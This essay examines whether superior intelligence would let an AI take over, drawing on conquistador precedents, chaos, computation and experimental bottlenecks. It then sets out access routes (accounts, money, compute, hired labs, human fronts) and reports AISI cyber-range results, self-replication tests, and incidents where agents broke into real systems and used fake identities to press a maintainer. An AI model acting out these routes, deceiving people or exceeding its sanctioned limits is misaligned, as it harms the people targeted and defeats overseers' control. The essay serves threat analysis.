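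Grace describes one exception in a footnote. If no individual human can solve a particular mathematical problem, humanity can't solve it, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician may surpass all of society. The same is true of other tasks where success depends on the single best mind rather than on the number of people working, but building a bomb is mostly not one of them.

Alice's problem was that she had to start from almost nothing, but an AI system is trained on a large part of humanity's written knowledge. Grace guesses that AI systems will also be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating with one another, so they may be in an even stronger position than the usual argument suggests. But people also learn by copying habits and through objects. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from the thinking that went into it, even if nobody wrote that thinking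 down. An AI that has only read about factories would lack some of this knowledge.

Bob also has rights and a place in society. How much he can do depends on whether he has a job, whether people listen to him, and whether he is a citizen or the president. People may decide not to give AI systems the same opportunities. If an AI does brilliant work, the company that owns it will normally get the money. Grace concludes that systems around or somewhat above human level probably would not destroy the world immediately or gain power as easily as people imagine. She still calls existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern".

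### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. His examples are three men who gained great power from small beginnings. Hernán Cortés knew very little about the Aztec empire when he arrived, but conquered it within about two years. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

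Kokotajlo thinks technology was only part of the reason. The Portuguese fought enemies whose weapons were much like their own, and he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He believes the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, including knowing how to find allies and when they could get away with breaking their word. He argues that if a modest advantage in these skills was enough for them, an AI might not need nanotechnology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

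Some readers objected that disease was mostly responsible for the Spanish conquests. Smallpox killed large numbers of people in Mexico and wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help the Portuguese in Asia, and that even if it reduced the strength of the American empires by 90%, the Spaniards were still hugely outnumbered. His critics replied that a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its power, because it can no longer organise itself. They also pointed out that Afonso mostly took trading ports, which is a smaller achievement than conquering a civilisation. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

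The critics are right that smallpox makes Mexico and Peru poor guides to how a healthy society would respond, but local allies may matter even more for the comparison with AI. When Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 native allies. One of the allied cities, Tlaxcala, had been thinking about rebelling against the Aztecs before it took in Cortés.

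This supports Kokotajlo's argument in one way, because it shows that a small group can take over by directing a much larger one. The Spaniards later betrayed the allies who had made their victory possible, and an AI might similarly advise one human faction against another and end up in charge of both. But Cortés could not have won through intelligence alone. He relied on the army the Tlaxcalans already had and on their existing quarrel with the Aztecs. He also claimed to represent a great king, which Kokotajlo concedes may have been crucial in getting local rulers to see him at all.

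The conquerors were also no more intelligent than the people they conquered, as far as anyone knows. Kokotajlo attributes their skill to experience. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent more than a hundred years building forts and seizing ports around Africa. He suggests that "perhaps" an AI's intelligence would give it the same benefits, and the conquests are a precedent for AI only if that guess is right. Defenders gain experience too. Later Inca forces, who were used to horses, won more of their open battles despite having far fewer soldiers.

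### Many copies of one AI

The evidence so far suggests that individual intelligence brings only modest power, while organised groups can have a great deal. A superintelligence could resemble an organised group more than one person, because its developers could run many copies of it. Dario Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he benefits if people believe its products are powerful. On his figures, one million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, which is at least a hundred times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. He adds that waiting for things to happen in the physical world may slow the copies down.

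Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that the danger does not require superintelligence. He thinks we would have "a civilization-level problem" if AI systems with roughly human skills wanted to disempower humanity and were about as numerous as people. Most objections from IQ don't apply to this argument, because it doesn't depend on how much power one clever individual can get.

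Copies may also cooperate better than people do. One reader of Patel's essay points out that a single AI can already act as a group, since it can copy itself and transfer its memories, and that AI systems can communicate with each other far more easily than with us. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines up to five companies each running a million copies of one to three of their smartest AIs, so that only about ten minds would decide almost everything. However, nearly identical minds are also likely to make the same mistakes, so if a model misunderstands Chinese politics, all of its copies will too.

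Grace compares AI systems with corporations, which are also much more capable than any individual, pursue their own goals and seek power. Corporations cause plenty of problems, but people have mostly kept them under control. She thinks anyone who expects AI to be worse should explain the difference. The most plausible difference seems to be that corporations consist of people, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. Copies of an AI that share the same aims might do none of these things. But a corporation can own property and sign contracts, while a million copies of an AI run on computers that somebody else owns and can switch off.

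Grace also separates the idea that people who already have more control tend to gain still more from the idea that the more intelligent side will gain control even if the other side starts with more of everything else. Governments and companies currently control nearly all of the world's money, weapons and computers, so the first idea favours humans. Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs is some evidence for the second, if experience can stand in for intelligence, but he needed help from the Aztecs' enemies. An AI collective might need less help because it would have its own workforce. Patel expects automated firms to gain ground through ordinary competition, in which case people would give up their head start voluntarily and gradually, through individual contracts.

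## How far can thinking replace experiments, time and physical work?

A million fast copies of an AI could do a lot of thinking, but they might spend much of their time waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that more thought can often replace an experiment or make it quicker. How often depends on the obstacle. A forecast may fail because tiny errors grow too fast. A calculation may be possible in theory but need more computing power than anyone will ever have. Some work takes time because cells have to grow and parts have to be delivered.

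### Chaos and the limits of prediction

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in the universe. He thought such an intellect would find nothing about the future uncertain. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, explains why even a superintelligence could not predict everything. Even an unlimited mind would do badly at some tasks involving chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. No instrument measures anything perfectly, so every forecast of such a system starts out slightly wrong and eventually becomes useless.

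The time for which a forecast stays useful is roughly

T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. According to *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, T depends mainly on λ, because the logarithm makes the other two quantities matter much less. Someone who measures the starting point 1,000 times more precisely adds only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the forecast. If errors grow by a factor of 2.7 each day, λ is 1 per day, and the better instrument buys about one extra week. An instrument a million times better buys two.

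Heninger (2023), who worked on the AI Impacts investigation, applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces between three round bumpers. Each bounce makes the error in the ball's position about five times larger. Even if a player could place the ball to within the width of an atom, the error would grow to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next one. Placing the ball 1,000 times more precisely would add just over four bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out doing much better than an atom's width, so a superintelligence would face the same limit of about 12 bounces.

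*Predictability* calls the formula too naive for any realistic system, partly because errors do not grow at a constant rate. In the atmosphere, for instance, small errors grow especially fast. Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* describes how tiny disturbances grow where moist air rises, then spread until they affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. The 2019 study *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* puts the useful range of current forecasts at around ten days. Cutting the error in the starting conditions to a tenth would add up to five more days, but the study suggests that some limit would remain even with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect data.

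*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges the two-week limit using GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of 732 GraphCast forecasts until the forecasts matched the actual weather. This reduced the error after ten days by 86%. A smaller set, adjusted over a longer period, was still measurably better than the unadjusted forecasts after 33 days. However, they could only make these adjustments because they already knew the outcome. Some of the improvement also came from compensating for GraphCast's mistakes, since the same starting conditions reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%.

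In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) tried to separate errors in the starting weather from errors in the model. Adjusting GraphCast itself improved its forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting weather. When they accepted changes to the starting weather only if both models' forecasts improved, the gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%, so these starting conditions may have been closer to the truth. But Eos' *AI Meets Its Match* reports that AI weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect, the growth of tiny disturbances into large ones. A model without it would make the weather look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit may be too strict, but nobody has yet shown how to forecast a month ahead without already knowing how the weather turned out.

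An intelligent agent may not need such forecasts. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who carry out plans in the same unpredictable world. People can also control some chaotic systems that they can't predict. For example, rapid vibration will hold a double pendulum upright. One reader of Heninger's essay *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* similarly argues that the better you can control outcomes, the less you need accurate long-range forecasts. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that returns it to them.

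These are good replies, so chaos gives people no general protection from a superintelligence. But control requires continuing access. According to AI Impacts, steering a chaotic system requires acting on it faster than its errors grow. Even a skilled pinball player loses control of the ball after walking away from the machine. An AI that could send one message or one parcel, and then could not act again, would be in much the same position.

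### Calculations that nobody can finish

The amount of calculation required might stop us from predicting how a molecule will behave, though chaos does not. Physicists have known the basic equation of chemistry, the Schrödinger equation, since the 1920s, and in principle it describes almost any material. But every electron affects every other electron, so a computer cannot deal with them one at a time.

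The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. A computer could represent the space around the atoms by a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. An exact description of the electrons would then need a separate number for each way of placing all 28 on the grid. That makes 1,000^28, or 10^84, numbers, which even a superintelligence could not store because there are fewer atoms than that in the observable universe.

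Scientists use approximations instead. They often want to calculate a material's band gap, the range of energies its electrons cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED, among other things. A quick method called LDA treats the electrons as if they were evenly spread, and it often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. GW is much more accurate, but in one published comparison it was still off by 7% for calcium oxide and 11% for zinc oxide.

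GW also becomes expensive much faster. The time LDA takes grows with the cube of the number of electrons, while the time GW takes grows with the fourth power. If a supercomputer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, and the two methods differ only in this respect, the times are roughly these:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
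| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

An approximation that works for one material can fail for another, and scientists usually find out by comparing it with measurements. Even an exact calculation would not be enough if they did not know what was in the sample. For example, a real piece of silicon contains impurities, and scientists cannot work out which ones from the Schrödinger equation.

Defenders of the argument from intelligence can reply that a superintelligence would find better approximations, and they may be right. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the equations, though it needed the laboratory data mentioned in section 2. Quantum computers may also speed up some problems in chemistry. Nobody has proved how accurate a fast approximation can be, so we can neither rule out nor assume a big improvement.

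Defenders can also point out that engineers rarely need exact answers. People made steel long before anyone understood electrons. Rough calculations can already narrow thousands of possible materials down to the few most promising, so a laboratory has to make only those. Here calculations replace many experiments, and it doesn't matter much if some of the predictions are wrong.

It matters much more when a plan has many steps and each relies on the one before. If an AI had a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right without testing, its chance of getting all ten right would be about 35%. Building diamond structures atom by atom, which section 7 discusses, would involve many such steps. The AI could test each step before starting the next, but then the project could go no faster than the tests.

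### Why faster thinking may not mean faster projects

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in the 1960s how much a computer gains when only part of its work gets faster. The same formula applies to research. If a share p of a project becomes s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes five years, with three years of thinking and two years of physical work, so p is 0.6. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster does the three years of thinking in about a day. The physical work still takes two years, because cells have to grow, parts have to arrive, and somebody has to repair the equipment when it breaks. The project therefore runs only about 2.5 times faster. Thinking a million times faster would make almost no further difference.

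If the AI also finds a way to do the physical work in a tenth of the time, the whole project takes about two and a half months, which is about 25 times faster than the original. Nearly all of this extra gain comes from shortening the physical work.

The 60% figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same AI, a project that is 99% thinking, as some mathematics might be, would run about 91 times faster, while one that is 10% thinking would run only 1.1 times faster. So an AI that transforms mathematics will not necessarily transform biology at the same rate.

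A superintelligence could shorten the physical work by running many experiments at once, if it had enough equipment. But this doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. If the two years consist of 24 such experiments, each taking a month, a hundred laboratories would be no faster than one. To finish sooner, the AI would have to invent a quicker experiment or learn enough from each result to need fewer of them. If it needed only six, the physical work would take six months.

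### How many experiments can better thinking save?

Yudkowsky believes that thinking could replace a great many experiments. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he imagines a version of Earth where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker in a code. Over roughly six weeks, people receive about four million bits of data, which turn out to be a picture of another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. By the time they have seen three, the best physicists have worked out much of how that universe behaves without touching anything in it.

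Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though he doesn't say it would believe the theory.

That qualification matters because, near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory differs from Newton's older one by around one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect. A superintelligence could think of both theories, but it would need a better instrument to find out which was right. Yudkowsky accepts that you can't learn about something from a bit of data that has no connection with it. The theoretical limit on learning, discussed in section 2, is very high, but reaching it would mean searching through every possible explanation, which he says would take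 infinite computing power.

The story ends with the humans escaping into the aliens' world. They read the aliens' physics papers, send designs to the aliens' laboratories, and trick an alien into mixing together some vials that arrive in the post. This takes three days of the aliens' time, which gives the humans half a billion years to think. The humans are thinking about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, whereas Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even with that advantage, they rely on experiments the aliens have already done and laboratories they have already built. The story illustrates well how much a mind could do with other people's data and equipment, but it is less helpful for judging what the mind could do without them.

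Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a position between Yudkowsky's and that of people who think intelligence will add very little. He borrows from economics the idea of a marginal return, which here means the benefit of a bit more intelligence when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and a project that is short of something else may likewise gain little from more intelligence. The return can be low because experiments are slow, data is missing, the subject is chaotic, people or laws stand in the way, or physics forbids the result. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of clever theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

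Amodei is much more hopeful about biology. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He argues that most progress in the field comes from roughly one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than on trying things at random. He also thinks that scientists could have made many of them years earlier. For example, he says that researchers had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a system bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

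CRISPR is a weaker example than it seems of a discovery that better thinking could have sped up. Researchers noticed the strange repeated DNA in the 1980s but did not know what it was for. Only in 2007 did an experiment show that it protects bacteria against viruses. A cleverer scientist might have guessed this sooner, but researchers spent some of those years gathering facts that nobody had.

Amodei does not expect progress to be 100 times faster. He says scientists have to repeat some experiments and redesign some equipment to learn things they could not deduce by logic. To run ten times faster, the five-year project would need to cut the time it spends on physical work to about a quarter. To run 100 times faster, it would need to cut that time to about a fortieth, and nearly everything would have to work on the first attempt.

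Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these bottlenecks over time, for example by developing tests on cells that replace tests on animals, though developing those tests would itself take experiments. One participant in a forum discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up the bottlenecks or get around them, but Amodei does not really claim this. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about how long it would take to get around them, and the answer probably differs between fields.

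Speed also affects whether people could stop a hostile AI. If a plan worked the first time, they might have only days to notice it. If it needed years of trials, the AI would have to rent a building, hire staff, explain the work to them and deal with anything that went wrong. Each trial would give somebody a chance to become suspicious. This helps only if people are looking, and even then they might not recognize the danger, because many legitimate laboratories do work that outsiders would find hard to understand.

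### Evidence from laboratories

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice helps beginners with physical work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading language models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

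Four people in the first group (5.2%) completed the three main tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the second. With only nine successes in total, the models could have made success anywhere from about four times less likely to 2.6 times more likely. The models seemed to help with some individual steps. For example, 69% of the people with AI succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of those without. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that a beginner with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, though they could not rule out that the models made no difference.

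Critics of the argument from intelligence can fairly say that these models did very well on written biology tests but made little difference in the laboratory. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any of the models, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. But the trial does not show that manual skill was the only problem, because the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Those are mistakes in thinking that a better model might avoid. A superintelligence would also have no particular reason to rely on beginners, and section 5 discusses how it might find more experienced people.

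AI has done better when experts used it to produce designs and then tested them. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King and colleagues (2025) used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the nearly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. This is remarkable because many parts of a genome have to be right at once for it to work. But the models had learned from natural genomes, which evolution had already tested.

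A success rate of about one in twenty may be good enough for a laboratory, which can test many designs at once, though it would be far too low for a plan that had to work the first time. If each design has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, a batch of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one that works. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a project can survive a thousand failed designs. But the project has to make and test the failed designs too, so it needs more equipment even if it doesn't need more time.

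Robotic laboratories take this approach much further. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make proteins. The model chose the experiments, the machines carried them out, and the results went back to the model. It reduced the cost by 40% after testing more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. It probably ran far more experiments than a human team would have, so thinking did not replace experiments here. But it needed only six rounds, and the number of rounds determines how long such a project has to take.

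It can be hard to tell how much of a discovery came from an AI's thinking and how much from earlier experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen says that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, counting only the time after Claude became involved would greatly underestimate the laboratory work behind the discovery. An AI could still save a lot of time by using existing results, but it would save much less on a weapon that nobody had tried to build.

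General-purpose robots could eventually take over more of the physical work. The automated laboratory that GPT-5 used handles liquids in standard plates, which is much easier than doing everything a technician does. A robot that could do the whole job might work 168 hours a week instead of 40, and that alone would make some tasks about four times faster, though cells would not grow faster. Someone would first have to build the robots in large numbers, and Binder's solar calculation in section 2 assumes that this has already happened. Until there are many such robots, an AI that needed unusual physical work done would mostly have to find people to do it.

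## How would an AI get access to the systems and resources it needs?

To hire someone for physical work, an AI would need money and an account to send it from, and most banks open accounts only for people who can prove their identity. A plan that starts with little access tends to involve getting several kinds of access like this, and an AI that is good at getting one kind could still fail to get the next.

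| Access | How intelligence could get it | What stands in the way | Who already gives it to AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks and accounts | Finding flaws in software, deceiving its users | Login checks, separation from the internet, security staff | Companies that let agents work in their systems |
| Money | Earning it, stealing it | Identity checks, spending limits, fraud detection | Owners who give an agent a budget |
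| Computing power | Renting it, taking over other people's machines | Identity checks, bills, owners who notice | AI companies and their customers |
| Physical equipment | Controlling machines through a network | Locks, operators, machines with no connection | Laboratories and factories that let agents run machines |
| People | Paying, persuading or deceiving them | Suspicion, the law, rules that require a second person's approval | Anyone who acts on an AI's advice without checking it |

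Intelligence should help most with finding flaws in software, which is largely a reasoning problem. It helps less with identity checks. An applicant without a passport, however intelligent, has to forge one, use somebody else's or find a business that doesn't ask. Criminals regularly get past identity checks in these ways, but each way creates another chance for somebody to notice.

### Access that people give away

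Most AI agents don't need to break into systems because people have already given them accounts. Cunningham (2026) notes in *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* that organisations already let agents work in their live systems, although nobody has settled the standards for controlling them. She summarises advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to give each agent its own identity, limit its permissions and monitor what it does. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same measures.

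Employees also give AI tools access without asking anyone. In Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, Cynthia Overby of Rocket Software says that almost half of employees use AI tools their employer has not approved, and that a third have shared company research or datasets with them. Cunningham and Overby both work for companies that sell security products, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

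People often grant the other kinds of access in the same way. GPT-5 could run the experiments described in section 4 because OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had connected it to a laboratory, and an agent that pays a company's bills can spend money because the company wants it to. This weakens the critics' case, since an AI may not have to overcome the obstacles in the table.

However, owners normally give an agent access for a particular job. An agent that orders stock for a shop can't use the shop's account to enter a power station, and the owner can close the account. A hostile AI would do better in a job that needed broad access, such as looking after a company's computers, if it behaved well until it was ready to act. That would require people's trust, but not necessarily superhuman intelligence.

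Sometimes the people who provide the access are hostile. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding tool to attack around thirty organisations. AI agents carried out about 80–90% of the operation. This case fits the third version of the claim in section 1, in which people supply the means.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

The best measurements of what a model can take for itself come from tests on computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds simulated networks called "cyber ranges" for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company's network. Taking it over fully requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take humans 20 hours.

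In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain that improvement. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

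Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, equivalent to nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, completing even the longest tasks so reliably that AISI could hardly measure their limits.

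In response, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

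This is good evidence for part of the argument from intelligence. The three models attacked the same simulated network, and greater skill made the difference between always failing and always succeeding. The result also gives us less reason to trust predictions that a particular defence will hold, since the experts who built this one expected it to last much longer.

Still, the models started from an unusually good position. AISI says a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login credentials (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The range had automated protection but no security team, and AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed, and calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI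 models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some UK company networks on their own.

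### Any network or a particular one

Getting into some share of networks is much easier than getting into a chosen one. If an AI has a chance p of getting into each of n organisations, and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting into at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each attempt to break into an organisation has only a 1% chance of success. An AI that tries 500 organisations has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one. If each attempt costs $168, like a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra, all 500 cost $84,000. An AI that needs to get into one particular network has a 1% chance on its first attempt, and its chances may get worse once the defenders know about it.

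Real attempts to break into different organisations would not be independent, because organisations that use the same software have the same flaws. An AI might get into many of them at once or into none, and early victims could warn the rest. But an AI that only needed money or somewhere to run could choose the weakest target, and many are weak. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts.

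Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in November that AI had not invented new ways to attack. In The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated "for far too long". His claim about new attacks fits ordinary targets better than Zero Energy, where Help Net Security says the models devised new techniques.

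### Agents on real systems

AI agents also reached real systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. They gained access to its production database, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. The research organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic's models also got into outside organisations' systems (section 1).

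AISI had its own incident later in July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI gave agents built on seven models access to the live internet. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and they made up about a fifth of the 43 runs with that model.

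In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to finish a difficult exercise, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe they couldn't do so within its limits. One agent also left behind accounts that later agents found and used, a small example of how agents might build on access that earlier ones gained.

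The unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI's staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering it. People can therefore cut off access quickly, but they have to notice the problem first. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said afterwards that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

These incidents show that AI agents can get into some ordinary internet-connected systems without being superintelligent and without anyone intending it. They are much weaker evidence about isolated and guarded systems, such as nuclear command networks, which may have no internet connection. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay within their test, so confinement can fail, but Hugging Face is a website that millions of people can reach. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and none of its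 agents tried to break out of their secure environment.

People have also used AI to attack governments. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department among recent targets. According to Engadget, an AI-powered hack disrupted some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. ITPro reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, expects a major attack similar to Australia's recent healthcare breach. Attacks in which people choose the target and provide the accounts give little evidence of what access an AI could get without help.

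### Computing power and copies

An AI that had escaped would need somewhere to run. In 2025, the UK institute published a set of tests called RepliBench, which divides self-replication into four parts:

- getting resources such as money and computing power
- copying the model's files out of its developer's computers
- setting up the copy elsewhere
- keeping it running

The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to 9 of the 20. The standard is generous, because a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would meet it. Outside a test, the failed attempts might alert someone. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

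In December 2025, the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report gave a success rate of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Today's models are much better at hacking, so that judgement should be tested again. A copy of a large model would still need a lot of specialised chips, and their owner could notice the electricity use or want to know who was paying.

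A model doesn't have to escape if its developer has published its files. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. In its 2025 tests, AISI found that open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best models. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Restricting who may use a new model therefore gives defenders some time, but perhaps only half a year.

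Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that hostile software could be harder to stop than a physical weapon. A runaway armed vehicle soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs, whereas software can copy itself and attack without any of them. Dubber and Lazar believe states will build cyber agents to threaten electricity, fuel and water supplies, and could lose control of these agents long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

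Software needs no fuel deliveries, but it needs computers and electricity, and both belong to somebody. One computer is easy to switch off, but switching off thousands that belong to different people in different countries might take a long time, particularly if hospitals or banks were using them. But the agents in this scenario start with a great deal of help, because a government builds them to attack infrastructure.

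### Money, machines and helpers

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models could run a business by putting Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, while people from the company Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into giving them discounts. Newer models did better in a second trial, described by Anthropic that December. But when the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the AI to give away its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

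These trials are about a year old, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't make mistakes like giving free snacks to journalists. The trials are more useful for showing what a shopkeeper needs from other people. Anthropic and Andon Labs provided the premises, the starting money and the labour, and an AI that wanted to earn money in secret would have to find some of these for itself. It might do better to sell work that needs no premises, such as programming, and give a human partner a share of the income for holding the account. But the partner could keep all the money, and the AI would have little chance of recovering it in court.

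An AI with money could probably hire experienced laboratory help. Companies such as Ginkgo Bioworks do laboratory work for paying customers, so the AI would not need to recruit anyone who shared its aims. This seriously weakens the argument that intelligence is useless without hands. But hiring works best for ordinary jobs. Skilled people are better than beginners at recognising a suspicious request, and many companies that make DNA to order check both the order and the customer.

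Some physical equipment is easier to reach than its designers intended. ITPro reports that energy companies and other critical industries have old systems that were never meant to be on the internet. An intruder who took control of such a system could do serious damage, but would be limited to what the equipment can do. For example, someone who hacks a water pump can stop the water but can't use the pump to build a weapon.

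### Defenders can use the same models

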